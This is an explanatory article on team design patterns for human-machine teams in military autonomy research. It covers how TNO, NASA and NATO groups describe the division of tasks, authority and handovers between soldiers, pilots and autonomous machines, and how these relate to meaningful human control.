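# Team design patterns for human-machine teams in military autonomy research

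## What a team design pattern is

A team design pattern is a reusable, named description of how the humans and machines in a team divide tasks, authority and information. It is usually a small diagram with a page of structured text. Designers use patterns to compare ways of organising a team, often before the machine exists. Much of the work on these patterns comes from defence research, because military drones and robots increasingly act without a person steering them, and someone has to settle which decisions people still make.

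*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates one of its patterns with a drone that surveys an area on its own while a soldier watches what its camera picks up. The drone is flying at the prescribed low altitude when civilians come into view, a situation the operation plan did not cover. Flying low gives a thorough inspection but intrudes on the civilians' privacy, so the soldier takes over and decides whether the drone stays low or climbs.

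The pattern assigns surveying to the drone and supervision to the soldier, and only the soldier may overrule the other. It specifies that the soldier must know, in time to act, where the drone is and whom it can see. It also specifies the event that changes this arrangement, in this case the soldier noticing civilians.

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a nearly identical arrangement called "Human moral decision maker". It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. The paper uses the same table format for each pattern, and the table for the village drone would look roughly like this.

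| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Human moral decision maker |
| Description | The drone surveys on its own. The soldier supervises, judges whether the situation has become morally sensitive, and takes over the decision if it has. |
| Structure | A diagram of the two stages: the drone works under supervision, then the soldier decides. |
| Requirements | The soldier must foresee morally sensitive decisions in time and understand what is at stake. The drone must be able to halt and resume at any moment. |
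| Advantages | The soldier is responsible for every moral decision, made or missed. The drone needs no moral competence. |
| Disadvantages | Too much to watch, or too little, can make the soldier miss the decision. A team that applies the pattern wrongly may turn the soldier into a scapegoat. |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. An operator with many drones loses track of what each one is doing, and an operator with too little to do gets drowsy. In either case, the operator doesn't notice the civilians and the drone keeps flying, which settles the question of their privacy by default. Making operators responsible for a decision they didn't see coming is a doubtful advantage. A strength of the format is that the table lists this weakness next to the claimed advantage.

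Van Diggelen and colleagues write in the 2023 chapter that patterns support human control but do not guarantee it. The team, or the organisation above it, still has to meet the pattern's requirements, for instance that a handover (the transfer of a task or of authority during a mission) does not take the soldier by surprise. The details of the handover, such as how the screen flags the civilians and how the soldier orders the drone to climb, belong in a different kind of document, an interaction design pattern. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) distinguish the team pattern, which sets out roles and responsibilities, from the interaction pattern, which specifies how those roles interact in a concrete situation.

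The idea also applies beyond vehicles. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, proposes using team design patterns to modernise the procedures of a headquarters staff.

### From architecture to software to teams

Design patterns come from the architect Christopher Alexander, who published *A Pattern Language* with colleagues in 1977. The book has 253 patterns in three parts, on towns, buildings and construction. Harvard Graduate School of Design's guide to the book, also titled *A Pattern Language* (2019), describes a pattern for parents who struggle to remain a couple when their children are always around. The solution is a part of the house that belongs to the two of them.

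For Alexander, a pattern sets out a problem that keeps coming up in the places where people live and work. It also gives the core of a solution, in terms general enough that nobody has to build it the same way twice. *Patterns for Dependable Design*, by Martin, Rouncefield and Sommerville, also quotes his stricter definition of a pattern as a rule that relates a context, a system of forces that arises in that context, and a configuration in which the forces resolve themselves. The village drone fits this definition quite well. The context is surveillance over a working radio link. The forces are the wish to inspect thoroughly, the villagers' privacy and the limits of one soldier's attention. The configuration is the division of work in the table above.

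Programmers adopted the idea in the 1980s. *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs* (Beck and Cunningham, 1987) reported on a system of five patterns used to design window-based user interfaces. *Design Patterns* (1994), by Erich Gamma and three co-authors, made patterns common among programmers. It kept Alexander's idea of a recurring problem in a context, and expressed the solutions in terms of classes and objects. Programmers who know a pattern by name can discuss a design without explaining it from scratch, and they learn in advance about mistakes that otherwise show up late.

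A set of patterns becomes a language when the patterns connect. Alexander's patterns form a network, and a designer moves through it from the larger patterns to the smaller ones that fill them in. Team patterns combine similarly. The pattern for the village drone joins two simpler ones, one in which a human monitors a machine for morally sensitive situations and one in which a human carries out a moral task. An arrow between them represents the passage of time. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO developed a common notation for such diagrams between 2018 and 2021.

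Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible patterns grows very quickly as designers nest and link them. They see two ways to handle this. A designer can lay out every combination and prune the set with theory and tests, which is systematic but depends on a good choice of initial pieces. Or a designer can solve one problem in one scenario and generalise from there, but may never notice a better arrangement.

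Some team design patterns are based on much more experience than others. Martin and colleagues, who collected patterns of cooperation in workplaces such as reception desks and call centres, looked for phenomena that recurred in at least two separate field studies. Most team patterns for military machines cannot meet that standard because many of the machines do not exist yet. Van der Waa and colleagues describe team design patterns in general as "proven solutions", but they leave the evaluation of their own four to future research and list as a drawback of the most autonomous one that nobody can implement it effectively yet. Unless someone has tested a team design pattern, it is safer to read it as a proposal that depends on its stated conditions.

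### Levels, loops and coactive design

Engineers had ways of describing how humans and machines share work long before they had team design patterns. The best known is the level of automation, a step on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the classic scale in 1978, and many others followed. Some rank systems by who has the authority to decide, others by who performs which task or by how the human supervises.

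In supervisory control, a person sets a machine to work, monitors it and steps in when necessary. A looser set of terms describes the person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Van Tuijn and colleagues use "in the loop" for a human who stays actively engaged in every step, "on the loop" for one who monitors and can intervene, and "out of the loop" for one who has left the system to operate by itself. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) also describes a human "before the loop", who gives all instructions in advance.

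These terms are useful but limited. The soldier in the village case is on the loop while the drone surveys and in the loop a moment later, so no single label describes the mission. A number on a scale is limited too. Two systems could both be correctly rated at the level where "the machine acts and the human may intervene", yet differ in ways that matter to the villagers, such as whether the soldier can see the civilians in time, what should prompt the intervention, and who flies the drone while the soldier thinks.

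A fixed task list also fails when one kind of task turns into another. It can assign surveying to the drone and privacy decisions to the soldier, but someone has to notice when surveying has become a privacy decision. Noticing this takes attention, and a list that sorts tasks by type has no natural place for it. Van der Waa and colleagues make it a separate task in their pattern and call it "moral supervision".

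Van Diggelen and colleagues object that keeping a person in or on the loop also burdens that person with the dull, time-consuming job of being a failsafe. Automating decisions may reduce an operator's awareness of the system and its surroundings, according to earlier research by Miller and Parasuraman cited in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023).

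Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out in 2014, starts from interdependence, or what each team member needs from the others to do its part. It requires every member, human or machine, to be observable, predictable and directable. Observable means that the others can tell its state and what it is doing, predictable means that they can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on it, and directable means that they can change what it does. For the village drone, this means at least that the soldier can see its camera image and planned path, can count on it to hold its course until told otherwise, and can order it to climb. Johnson later worked on team design patterns with Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, and the two approaches fit together well. In 2021, Jan Maarten Schraagen, also of TNO, and co-authors demonstrated design patterns meant to provide these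 three properties in several teams of humans and semi-autonomous machines.

Coactive design's advantage over a levels-of-automation scale is less clear in practice than its advocates suggest. Stensrud and colleagues, who work in Norwegian defence research, compared the approaches for an F-35 fighter that flies with a "loyal wingman", a drone that scouts ahead of the crewed aircraft. They theorised that levels of automation suit simple, stable situations, where planners can divide the work beforehand, and that coactive design suits complex, fast-changing ones, where the team needs constant feedback. They then rated the approaches based on workshops with military officers, and report that the results largely supported the theory.

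Against a complex enemy air defence, levels of automation scored "high" on coordination, while coactive design scored only "medium". Coactive design did better on cost, which was rated medium rather than high, because planners who use levels of automation must define in great detail what to delegate. The researchers call these findings preliminary and suggest using the two approaches together. Team design patterns allow this. For example, van Tuijn and colleagues built theirs on a scale of eight named levels, with different levels for different steps of the same decision.

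### Situation awareness and meaningful human control

Situation awareness is one of two terms that recur in almost every pattern for military use. It means an accurate grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. For the soldier, this means knowing what the drone is doing and what surrounds it. The standard model, by the psychologist Mica Endsley, includes projection into the near future, such as working out where a moving object will soon be. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass extend the term to ethical and legal factors, so a soldier who sees people on the screen but does not register that their privacy is at stake has incomplete situation awareness.

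Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans can make informed and timely choices that determine what an AI system does, especially in the use of force. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Exactly what such control requires is still disputed.

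*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems* (van Diggelen, 2019) presents a NATO research team's definition of meaningful human control, under which humans must be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not. To do this, they need freedom of choice, enough understanding of the situation and the system, and some ability to predict what the system will do.

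The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues sets a stricter test, under which humans make all the moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that a human has already made. A guided torpedo passes because someone chose the target before launch. An uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is a harder case. According to the chapter, the boundary is not sharp and depends on expert judgement.

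The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the village. A soldier with a clear picture, enough time and a working control has the influence that the NATO wording requires. But if that soldier looks away and the drone flies low over a family's courtyard, the stricter definition is arguably not met, because the machine has made the choice by default.

### TNO and the NATO research groups

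Most of the work on team design patterns comes from researchers at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, which has a department for human-machine teaming. Their customer for the project in the 2023 chapter was the Dutch Ministry of Defence, which wants to deploy autonomous robots and has committed to keeping them under meaningful human control. This relationship is relevant to the chapter's argument for restricting autonomy to certain contexts rather than banning the technology outright.

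The NATO team behind the 2019 definition was labelled HFM-ET-178. "HFM" stands for the Human Factors and Medicine panel, one of seven committees that oversee the activities of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), according to NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024). The STO coordinates a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts from government laboratories, universities and industry, who were running some 400 activities in 2024. An eighth committee, for emerging technologies, was due to start work in 2025, according to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*.

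At least four nations must back a new activity, its committee must support it unanimously, and a board of senior national science officials must approve it. An idea that needs more development first goes to an exploratory team, which studies whether it merits a larger effort. If it does, a research task group of national experts works on it for at most three years. Van Diggelen's slides list TNO in the exploratory team on human control alongside American, British, German and Swedish research bodies. The nations pay for their own researchers, and the groups produce technical reports, demonstrations and conference proceedings. A pattern in such a report is advice from researchers to the armed forces, which remain free to organise their teams differently.

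## 2016 to 2020: first pattern sets and a NATO trial

In July 2016, researchers from Germany, the United States and the Netherlands presented patterns for human-machine teams at a conference in Toronto. Members of a NATO task group, HFM-247, were trying out such patterns on their own projects. Many of these researchers called the subject "human-autonomy teaming". Most of the patterns came from systems still in development, so the papers are better evidence of what a pattern can describe than of whether it works.

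### Workers, tools and agents

Axel Schulte, Diana Donath and Douglas Lange supplied the notation that the American papers used. They worried that engineers used the word "autonomous" so loosely that discussions made no progress. They also objected to the habit in systems engineering of placing the operator outside the system boundary.

In their method, a designer describes the work before anyone chooses a machine. The designer first writes down the work objective, which is the mission and usually comes as an order from someone else, and then the inputs, such as fuel, weather and airspace rules, and the output. For an airline flight, the airline's dispatchers set the objective and receive status reports, while air traffic control runs a parallel process that exchanges requests and clearances with the crew. The designer then decides who does what on board.

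A work system has two roles, worker and tool. A worker knows and understands the objective and pursues it on their own initiative. A tool performs a task when a worker tells it to. By definition, every work system has at least one human worker.

A cognitive agent, meaning software that can perceive, plan and decide, can take either role. In delegation, the agent is one of the tools, and the human hands it a task. In an associate system, the agent works next to the human and helps unprompted, for instance by pointing out something the human has missed. Hybrid systems combine the two. Suppose that one operator has to get photographs of a bridge from a drone. The hybrid pattern would contain these elements:

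- a human operator, in the worker role, who has received the objective
- a cognitive agent, also in the worker role and drawn as a small R2-D2, which knows the objective and assists the operator
- a blue connector between these two, for a "heterarchical" relationship, in which they cooperate and neither is the other's subordinate
- another cognitive agent, in the tool role, which flies the drone
- a green arrow from the operator to that agent, for a hierarchical relationship, in which the operator assigns tasks
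- a further green arrow from the flying agent to the autopilot and camera, which it operates

Delegation lets one person run more vehicles, but it also brings familiar automation problems, such as operators losing track of the situation. The assisting agent is meant to counteract these problems. To do so, it has to infer the operator's mental state, which is difficult for software.

Schulte, Donath and Lange added that an agent in the worker role may not set or question the objective, and that no agent or tool may rank above a human in the hierarchy. Schulte and Donath's group had earlier defined autonomy as the authority to set one's own objective, and reserved it for humans. The drone over the village is not autonomous by that definition, no matter how little the soldier supervises it.

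### Command posts and helicopters

A drawing of this kind doesn't show when to use the arrangement or what burdens it places on the people in it. Lange and Robert Gutzwiller added that information in text, under headings borrowed from software patterns: intent, motivation, applicability, structure, and the requirements and consequences for the human. Their examples came from IMPACT, a project that aimed to let a few people control many teams of unmanned vehicles. They were building a task manager for its operators, a program that reads sources such as the command post's chat messages, detects new tasks and assigns each one to a person or to software.

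Nobody can list in advance every task a command post will face, so the task manager in the "instructor and student" pattern learns from its user. When the operator creates a task, or deletes one that the program created by mistake, that action becomes a training example. This is an early team pattern for behaviour learned from data rather than set by a programmer's rules. Lange and Gutzwiller name two sensible drawbacks. A busy operator may not bother to teach the program, and the operator will rightly lose trust in it if its data or algorithms are poor.

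A "working agreement" is a set of user-defined rules for how the program may allocate tasks, which makes the program more predictable. "Ultimate override" lets the operator take full control without negotiation and regardless of any agreement. Lange and Gutzwiller recommend it wherever law or ethics requires a responsible human, or where the software's models are known to be inadequate. They acknowledge that the team then loses its shared understanding and the agent becomes only a narrow technical expert. They also suspect that an override could lead people to trust the automation more, because they can always stop it, or to trust it too little.

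Lange and Gutzwiller had taken these patterns from the research literature and had yet to run the experiments that would measure their effects.

Miller (2016), in *Sub-patterns for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, concentrated on the green arrow, which shows the human delegating to the machine. Delegation covers too many arrangements to guide a design, so he split it into variants and tied each to the problem it solves. Designers must balance the human's workload, the machine's unpredictability and the competence of the whole system. Handing over a task reduces workload, but the human then knows less about what will happen. For a given level of competence, a designer can trade workload against unpredictability, and sometimes a better design reduces both.

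Miller tried his scheme on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system that helped the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter. When the helicopter met an enemy, the system could recommend places to take cover and prepare a contact report for headquarters.

| Dimension | Recommending cover | Reporting the contact |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew specifies | A goal, plus constraints and values that define good cover | A goal, plus limits on when the report may go out without approval |
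| Gap between instruction and action | Almost none | Some, because the crew authorises automatic sending before the mission |
| Size of the task | Very narrow: compute and display locations | Slightly larger: prepare, display and send |
| Stages of the work | Gathering and analysing information | The same, plus carrying out an action |
| Autonomy | Very high: the crew cannot interrupt the recommendation | Intermediate: the crew usually reviews the report first |

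The last row shows that a single level of automation can be misleading. Recommending cover gets a higher rating than the function that may send a message off the aircraft before anyone has read it, even though the pilots can ignore the recommendation.

Miller's dimensions also include whether the design assumes a continuous radio link. If the link may drop, the machine needs more freedom or the humans need to plan more beforehand. He presents all of this as a preliminary vocabulary. His two examples show that it can be used to distinguish similar functions, but they do not test whether it helps designers make better choices.

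### One pilot in the cockpit

NASA applied Schulte's symbols to a system with more people. It was studying domestic airline flights with one pilot on board, supported by cockpit automation and a ground dispatcher who follows many flights. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues worked through a fuel leak scenario on a flight from San Francisco to Boston and added a symbol or link whenever a step required one.

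The cockpit automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. A simple sensor could do this, so the researchers drew the automation as a tool with a communication link. The pilot requests a diagnosis, and the automation reports a leak in the left tank. For this step, the researchers redrew it as a cognitive agent under the pilot's supervision. The pilot tells the agent to manage the fuel, and it opens the cross-feed and switches off the right-hand pumps so that the engines draw from the leaking tank.

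Next, the pilot and the dispatcher agree that the flight must divert. This is a cooperative link. The dispatcher delegates the planning to another agent on the ground and sends the resulting flight plan to the pilot, who inspects and accepts it. The pilot has the cockpit agent arrange the diversion with air traffic control and orders it to proceed once the controllers approve.

The researchers then applied the finished diagram to the case of a thunderstorm near Chicago. It needed only small changes, mainly because the pilot negotiated directly with air traffic control. They call the fit "perhaps unsurprising", since NASA's concept for single-pilot flight had already fixed who was responsible for what. This made the thunderstorm a fairly easy test of whether the pattern generalises.

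The scenario in which a pilot becomes a threat was much harder. A flight from Denver is on its final approach to Washington when the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. Air traffic control orders a correction. The agent calculates the last moment the pilot can turn back, warns the pilot, locks the pilot out and returns the aircraft to its course. The researchers had real cases in mind, including Germanwings flight 9525, which a pilot deliberately crashed in 2015.

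Here the agent supervises the human, an arrangement that Schulte, Donath and Lange had ruled out. In the notation, the difference is a small change to one link. Shively and colleagues found this odd, because control of an airliner had passed from a person to a program. They suggested adding an explicit element for authority, which their notation lacked.

The dispatcher's position is unclear for the same reason. The scenario assumes that the dispatcher can give control back to the pilot, but the step in which the agent reports the lock-out needs only a communication link. The researchers presume that the dispatcher would then start cooperating with the agent or take over its supervision. The diagrams show who is connected to whom, but they leave out much of what someone specifying a control arrangement (who may decide what, when, and with what information) would need to know about who can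 overrule whom.

The exercise still helped diagnose a problem before anyone had built the agent. Shively and colleagues ran an extreme case through the diagram and found that the agent would need more authority than anyone had assigned to it.

They also admit to spending "considerable time" debating whether a given piece of automation was an agent or a tool, and which kind of link joined two team members. To settle these questions and make the patterns precise, they used older measures that patterns were supposed to improve on, including Sheridan's levels of automation. The agent that manages the leaking fuel scored nine on Sheridan's scale because it informs the pilot only if necessary.

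### Proto-patterns and work agreements

Mark Neerincx, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Leo van Breda wrote the 2016 Dutch paper on robots in disaster response. The *Team Design Patterns* page in TU Delft's online pattern library summarises it. Each pattern description states whether the actors are humans, agents or robots, whether they supervise each other or collaborate, and whether they work in the same place. It also gives the pattern's status, with "proto" meaning still under construction and "grounded" meaning supported by evidence, for example from an experiment.

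The status label is a modest addition that the American papers lacked, and it lets a reader tell a tested pattern from a proposal.

One of the paper's three example patterns keeps an operator close to the workstation when an event may soon require immediate action. Another manages several simultaneous interactions between humans and agents. The third lets a human make adjustable agreements with an agent about who does which tasks. TU Delft notes that the paper's descriptions did not yet separate team design patterns from interaction design patterns.

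Work agreements stayed in use the longest. A work agreement is an explicit, adjustable commitment between team members about who does what, and when. In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) looked for the smallest set of concepts that could express one, and arrived at six. The example in the table is invented, but it resembles agreements that the researchers tried with firefighters.

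| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor | Whoever receives the commitment | The team leader |
| Debtor | Whoever must carry it out | A ground robot |
| Antecedent | The condition that triggers it | The leader's workload is high |
| Consequent | The task that follows | Hold back routine notifications |
| Lifespan | When the commitment expires | At the end of this outing |
| Acceptance | Whether both parties have committed to it | Yes, for both |

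Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, explain how an agreement's fields work together. An agreement can have several creditors and debtors, but nobody can be both a creditor and a debtor at once. An agreement with no lifespan applies generally. An accepted agreement becomes "active" only when its antecedent becomes true, and the debtor must then carry out the consequent or adopt it as a goal.

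This is more precise than a green arrow because it states who owes what to whom, and under which condition, in a form that software can process. But the program that acts for the debtor also determines whether the agreement is active. If the robot's software fails to detect that the condition has been met, the robot breaks its commitment and its own records show no error.

### Firefighters in Rotterdam

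TRADR, a European research project on robots for disaster response, used the framework. Its teams, each with a leader, two ground robot operators and a drone pilot, explored the site of a simulated industrial accident. The researchers tested the system in Rotterdam in 2017, at a fire brigade school in June and at a training plant in November.

The agreements covered communication and task allocation, and team members could accept or change them on screen during a mission. Mioch and colleagues report that the robot showed the adaptive behaviour they wanted, and that the tests led them to refine the framework. The firefighters agreed that a team with robots needs explicit agreements about communication and tasks. However, their team leaders wanted different settings, and the right settings also depended on the mission and the task. This supports the decision to make agreements adjustable, because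 no single agreement would work everywhere.

The team's workload affected when the robot sent notifications. A human observer watched the team and entered workload values into the database during the mission. The test showed that an agreement can respond to a person's mental state once someone supplies it, but it left open how the system could measure that state itself, a problem that Schulte's associate system also has.

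Other inputs were less reliable. The system was supposed to follow the mission through the team's conversation, which provided input for both the task list and the agreements. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues call the November speech-processing results "disappointing". They had little training data, the tasks had changed since earlier exercises, and the firefighters improvised in English, which they did not speak fluently. The automatic triggers that should have marked tasks as started or finished never fired, so the team had to update everything by hand.

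In practice, the team often didn't enter its tasks and status changes. It entered only 23% of them during one outing and 56% during another. The researchers later estimated from the recordings that the automatic system would have caught 73% and 88%, respectively, had its triggers worked. These estimates may be too high because they come from reconstructing a test in which the system failed. The firefighters said they would welcome an automatic list because updating one took their attention off the mission, but they worried that errors in it could cause dangerous confusion.

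If a pattern includes conditions, the robot must be able to detect when they are met. For example, it can follow an agreement that begins "when the operator reports the area clear" only if it registers the report. Otherwise the agreement will not work, even if it is well written and everyone has accepted it.

The TRADR system also learned, in a deliberately limited way. If a team leader linked a new type of task to a kind of hazard, such as "inspect" to a fire, the software proposed that task the next time someone found a fire. The researchers let the leader initiate these changes because people find it hard to know how far to trust an agent whose behaviour shifts over time. They thought this avoided the problem but had not yet tested it with firefighters.

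Work agreements and team patterns remained closely linked after TRADR. In *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a master's thesis with a TNO supervisor, Leijnse (2021) developed them further for first responders who work with software agents.

### The NATO group's trial

Shively and colleagues report that members of HFM-247 applied the NASA team's method to their own projects to test how widely it applied and how useful it was. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Shively, 2017), a progress report to the group's May 2017 meeting in Pittsburgh, lists developing patterns as one of four goals, along with a conceptual model of human-machine teaming, simulations to test that model, and a reusable software agent.

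The NASA researchers developed one candidate pattern, "bi-directional communication", with Gilles Coppin. *Beyond Point Design* (Lachter, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) presents it in the format of the 1994 software patterns. The human and the automation each identify the problem, analyse it and generate options. They use a shared channel to exchange constraints, the weight each gives to different considerations, their confidence and their reasons. The pattern is meant to bring input from everyone relevant into the decision and to make the system less brittle. One of its labelled elements is authority, which the cockpit diagrams had lacked.

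They illustrate the principles with car navigation. A driver could specify alternative routes in advance and tell the system to leave the planned route only if this saves more than ten minutes. Because the driver and system share a set of named routes, the system can explain a change in terms the driver already knows. They settle before departure what would take too long to discuss on the road, much as the helicopter crew authorised its reports before the mission.

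Lachter and colleagues warn that the pattern may not apply in urgent situations, or with automation that lacks structure, such as neural networks. This is because the pattern depends on a machine that can give its reasons and its confidence in a form the operator can use. Both limits seriously restrict the pattern's military use, because military decisions are often urgent and much of the newer software learns from data.

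NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel held a specialists' meeting on human-autonomy teaming (HFM-300) in the United Kingdom in October 2018 and published the proceedings as *Human Autonomy Teaming* (2019). It remained unclear how useful the pattern approach was. NASA's researchers had checked their diagrams against scenarios they wrote themselves, and the Rotterdam exercises had tested work agreements in one system. Neither compared teams designed with patterns to teams designed without them.

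## 2018 to 2021: the Dutch pattern language

The 2016 notation showed who was connected to whom in a human-machine team, but it was less suited to showing how a team rearranges itself during a mission, for instance when a soldier takes over from a drone. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, Van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues (2019) proposed a library of patterns and a language for writing them. They argued that team members react to each other, which produces behaviour that nobody built into any one member. Perfecting the drone and training the soldier separately may therefore still produce a poor team.

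Later in 2019, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson presented a simple graphical language in a conference paper titled *Team Design Patterns*. They set four aims for it, which van Stijn (2021), in *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, quotes in full. A pattern should be:

- simple enough for non-experts to discuss
- general enough to cover many kinds of teamwork
- descriptive enough to tell one solution from another
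- structured enough to lead from an intuitive sketch to a formal specification

The first and last aims conflict, because a commander should be able to read the drawing in a minute, but the engineer who builds the drone needs far more detail. TNO therefore paired the drawing with a structured text. Van Diggelen (2019) had already listed the same four aims in *Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides for a NATO seminar in June, and noted that the language focuses on nesting and time.

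### Drawing the work

A drawing has one or more frames, each showing who does what during one phase of a mission. In TNO's later drawings, humans are round figures and machines are angular ones. Van der Waa and colleagues use the word "work" rather than "tasks" because an actor may do something useful that nobody ordered.

The language classifies work as physical or cognitive, and as direct, indirect or off-task. Physical work means handling tangible objects, and cognitive work means processing information. Direct work brings the team closer to its goal. Indirect work makes the team more effective or efficient without bringing it closer to the goal, and off-task work does neither. The drone does direct physical work when it flies its survey track over the village. The soldier who watches the drone is doing indirect cognitive work, and a soldier who fills in a leave request is doing off-task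 work.

These labels depend on how the goal is worded. Watching out for the villagers' privacy is indirect work if the goal is to survey the village, but it looks a lot like direct work if the goal is to survey the village without intruding on anyone. A planner who wants to save on staff will probably cut indirect work first, so the wording can affect which work gets cut.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe three recurring forms of indirect work in the patterns. An actor on standby is ready to respond when another actor asks for help. A supervising actor monitors others for events that require intervention. In a handover, actors tell each other how far the work has progressed, what threats and opportunities they see, and what they do not know. A soldier on standby depends on the drone to detect civilians and call for help, while a supervising soldier has to notice them without being alerted.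 The two roles can look alike, since in both a person sits near a screen while a machine works.

The symbols changed within a few years. On a 2022 TU Delft course page that restates the 2019 definitions, a figure's head is filled in for cognitive work and the object in its hands for physical work. Dark red means direct work, pale red indirect work and dark grey off-task work. Van der Waa and colleagues draw figures lifting labelled blocks. Solid blocks are direct work, patterned blocks are indirect work, and several figures under one block are doing joint work. Red marks work that involves moral decisions, and blue marks all other work. The language is meant to be intuitive, but a red symbol can mean "direct" in one drawing and "moral" in another.

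Solid arrows connect the frames in order. A dashed arrow from an actor to a solid arrow means that the actor initiates that change.

Van Stijn explains the notation with a blind man, Jason, whose robot guide dog is taking him to a doctor's appointment. At a junction they need to turn right, but someone cries for help from the left. Van Stijn draws three possible teams:

1. The dog guides and Jason follows. The drawing has a single frame, so a team built this way might simply walk on.
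2. Jason also scans for anything unusual, which is indirect work. If he hears the cry, he can start a second frame, in which the dog stands still while he decides whether to change the route.
3. The dog scans too, and either of them can start the second frame. The dog then supports Jason's decision, for example by judging how urgent the cry sounds or reminding him how urgent his appointment is.

The first drawing is useful mainly because it can show a design team that they don't yet know what should happen when something unexpected comes up.

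Nesting means that a pattern can contain a more detailed one. The block labelled "handover" in a mission drawing might contain a small pattern in which the drone reports its position, the soldier repeats it back and the drone releases the controls. This keeps the top drawing simple, but a commander who reads only that drawing will not learn whether the handover takes longer than the situation allows.

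### From teleoperation to supervisory control

Van Diggelen's seminar slides present one pattern, teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine from a distance, as structured text. The slides show supervisory control only in pictures, so the right-hand column of the table is a reconstruction in the same text format. It uses the village drone as its example, and the human's engagement value is illustrative.

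| Field | Teleoperation | Supervisory control (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Use when | The machine can do little by itself, and skilled operators are available | The machine can do the job by itself in expected conditions, and an operator is free to watch and step in |
| Positive effect | Control clearly lies at one point, with the operator | The operator no longer has to steer |
| Negative effect | Heavy task load for the operator | The operator may notice trouble too late |
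| Example | Remote control of a drone | A drone surveys a village while a soldier watches |
| Actors | One human, one machine | Unchanged |
| Human performs | Teleoperating, engagement 1.0 | Supervising, engagement 0.3 |
| Machine performs | Teleoperating, engagement 0.1; performing instructions, engagement 1.0 | Navigating, engagement 1.0; flying, engagement 1.0 |
| Kind of work | Teleoperating is direct and cognitive; performing instructions is direct and physical | Supervising is indirect and cognitive; navigating is direct and cognitive; flying is direct and physical |
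| Relevance | On-task | Unchanged |
| Monitoring | Lists both actors, by sound | The human monitors the machine, by sight |

The teleoperation text already describes joint work, since the human and the machine both perform "teleoperating". The human is fully engaged in it and the machine hardly at all, perhaps because the machine only relays commands and images.

A designer could begin the conversion by raising the machine's engagement in teleoperating to 0.5, which might describe a drone that holds its altitude and avoids trees while the operator steers. The operator's value would drop somewhat, and every other field could stay as it is.

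In the next, more drastic change, the operator stops steering. Supervising replaces teleoperating in the human's entries, and the human's work changes from direct to indirect. The machine, whose only task of its own used to be carrying out instructions, now has to work out where to go, which is direct cognitive work. Adjusting the engagement values could not have produced this change, because the human now has a different job rather than a smaller share of the old one.

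The monitoring field also has to change. In the original, it specifies sound, although drone operators rely heavily on a camera image, and it is attached to the task rather than to either actor, so it is unclear who listens to whom. Under supervisory control the field must specify who monitors whom, because the human now only watches the machine. The conditions of use and the effects follow from this new division of work. The operator's burden is now staying alert rather than having too much to do.

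The slides do not define the engagement scale, but 1.0 presumably means full involvement in a task. The machine's two values for teleoperation add up to 1.1, so they cannot be shares of a fixed capacity. This limits their use in planning. If supervising one drone has an engagement of 0.3, it does not follow that one soldier can supervise three.

The converted pattern still cannot handle the civilians. When they come into view, the soldier has to take over, and the team switches from supervisory control back to teleoperation. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, draw such a combination and call it "phased autonomy". A human does a task manually and then chooses to hand it to the machine. They say designers often overlook the handover phase between the manual and the autonomous phase. Designers also often overlook, they say, that even in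 the highly autonomous phase the human spends a little attention on monitoring the machine, in case they have to take the task back.

The teleoperation text has no field for what triggers a switch, who may start it or how long it may take. The arrows in the drawing show the order of events and who takes the initiative, but the rest has to be written out. Without these fields, nobody could formally verify the arrangement. In their 2023 chapter, Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledged that patterns should also address the conditions and procedures for transferring tasks.

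### Patterns that a machine can use

The first paper of 2019 described two uses for patterns. During development, designers choose patterns and build machines that fit them. During operation, the machine itself uses patterns to help the team develop and to deal with problems as they arise.

The operational use helps to explain why the language includes bad teamwork. According to TU Delft, a pattern can be constructive or destructive, and can apply to one member or the whole team. Constructive patterns are worth encouraging. The paper's examples, from spaceflight and railways, include a huddle for solving problems and a display called Resiliencer that helps a team reflect after an action. Destructive patterns damage the team. For example, an overloaded operator might stop answering a drone's messages, and the drone might repeat them, putting the operator further behind. No designer would choose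 this pattern, but a drone that recognised it could hold back messages that can wait.

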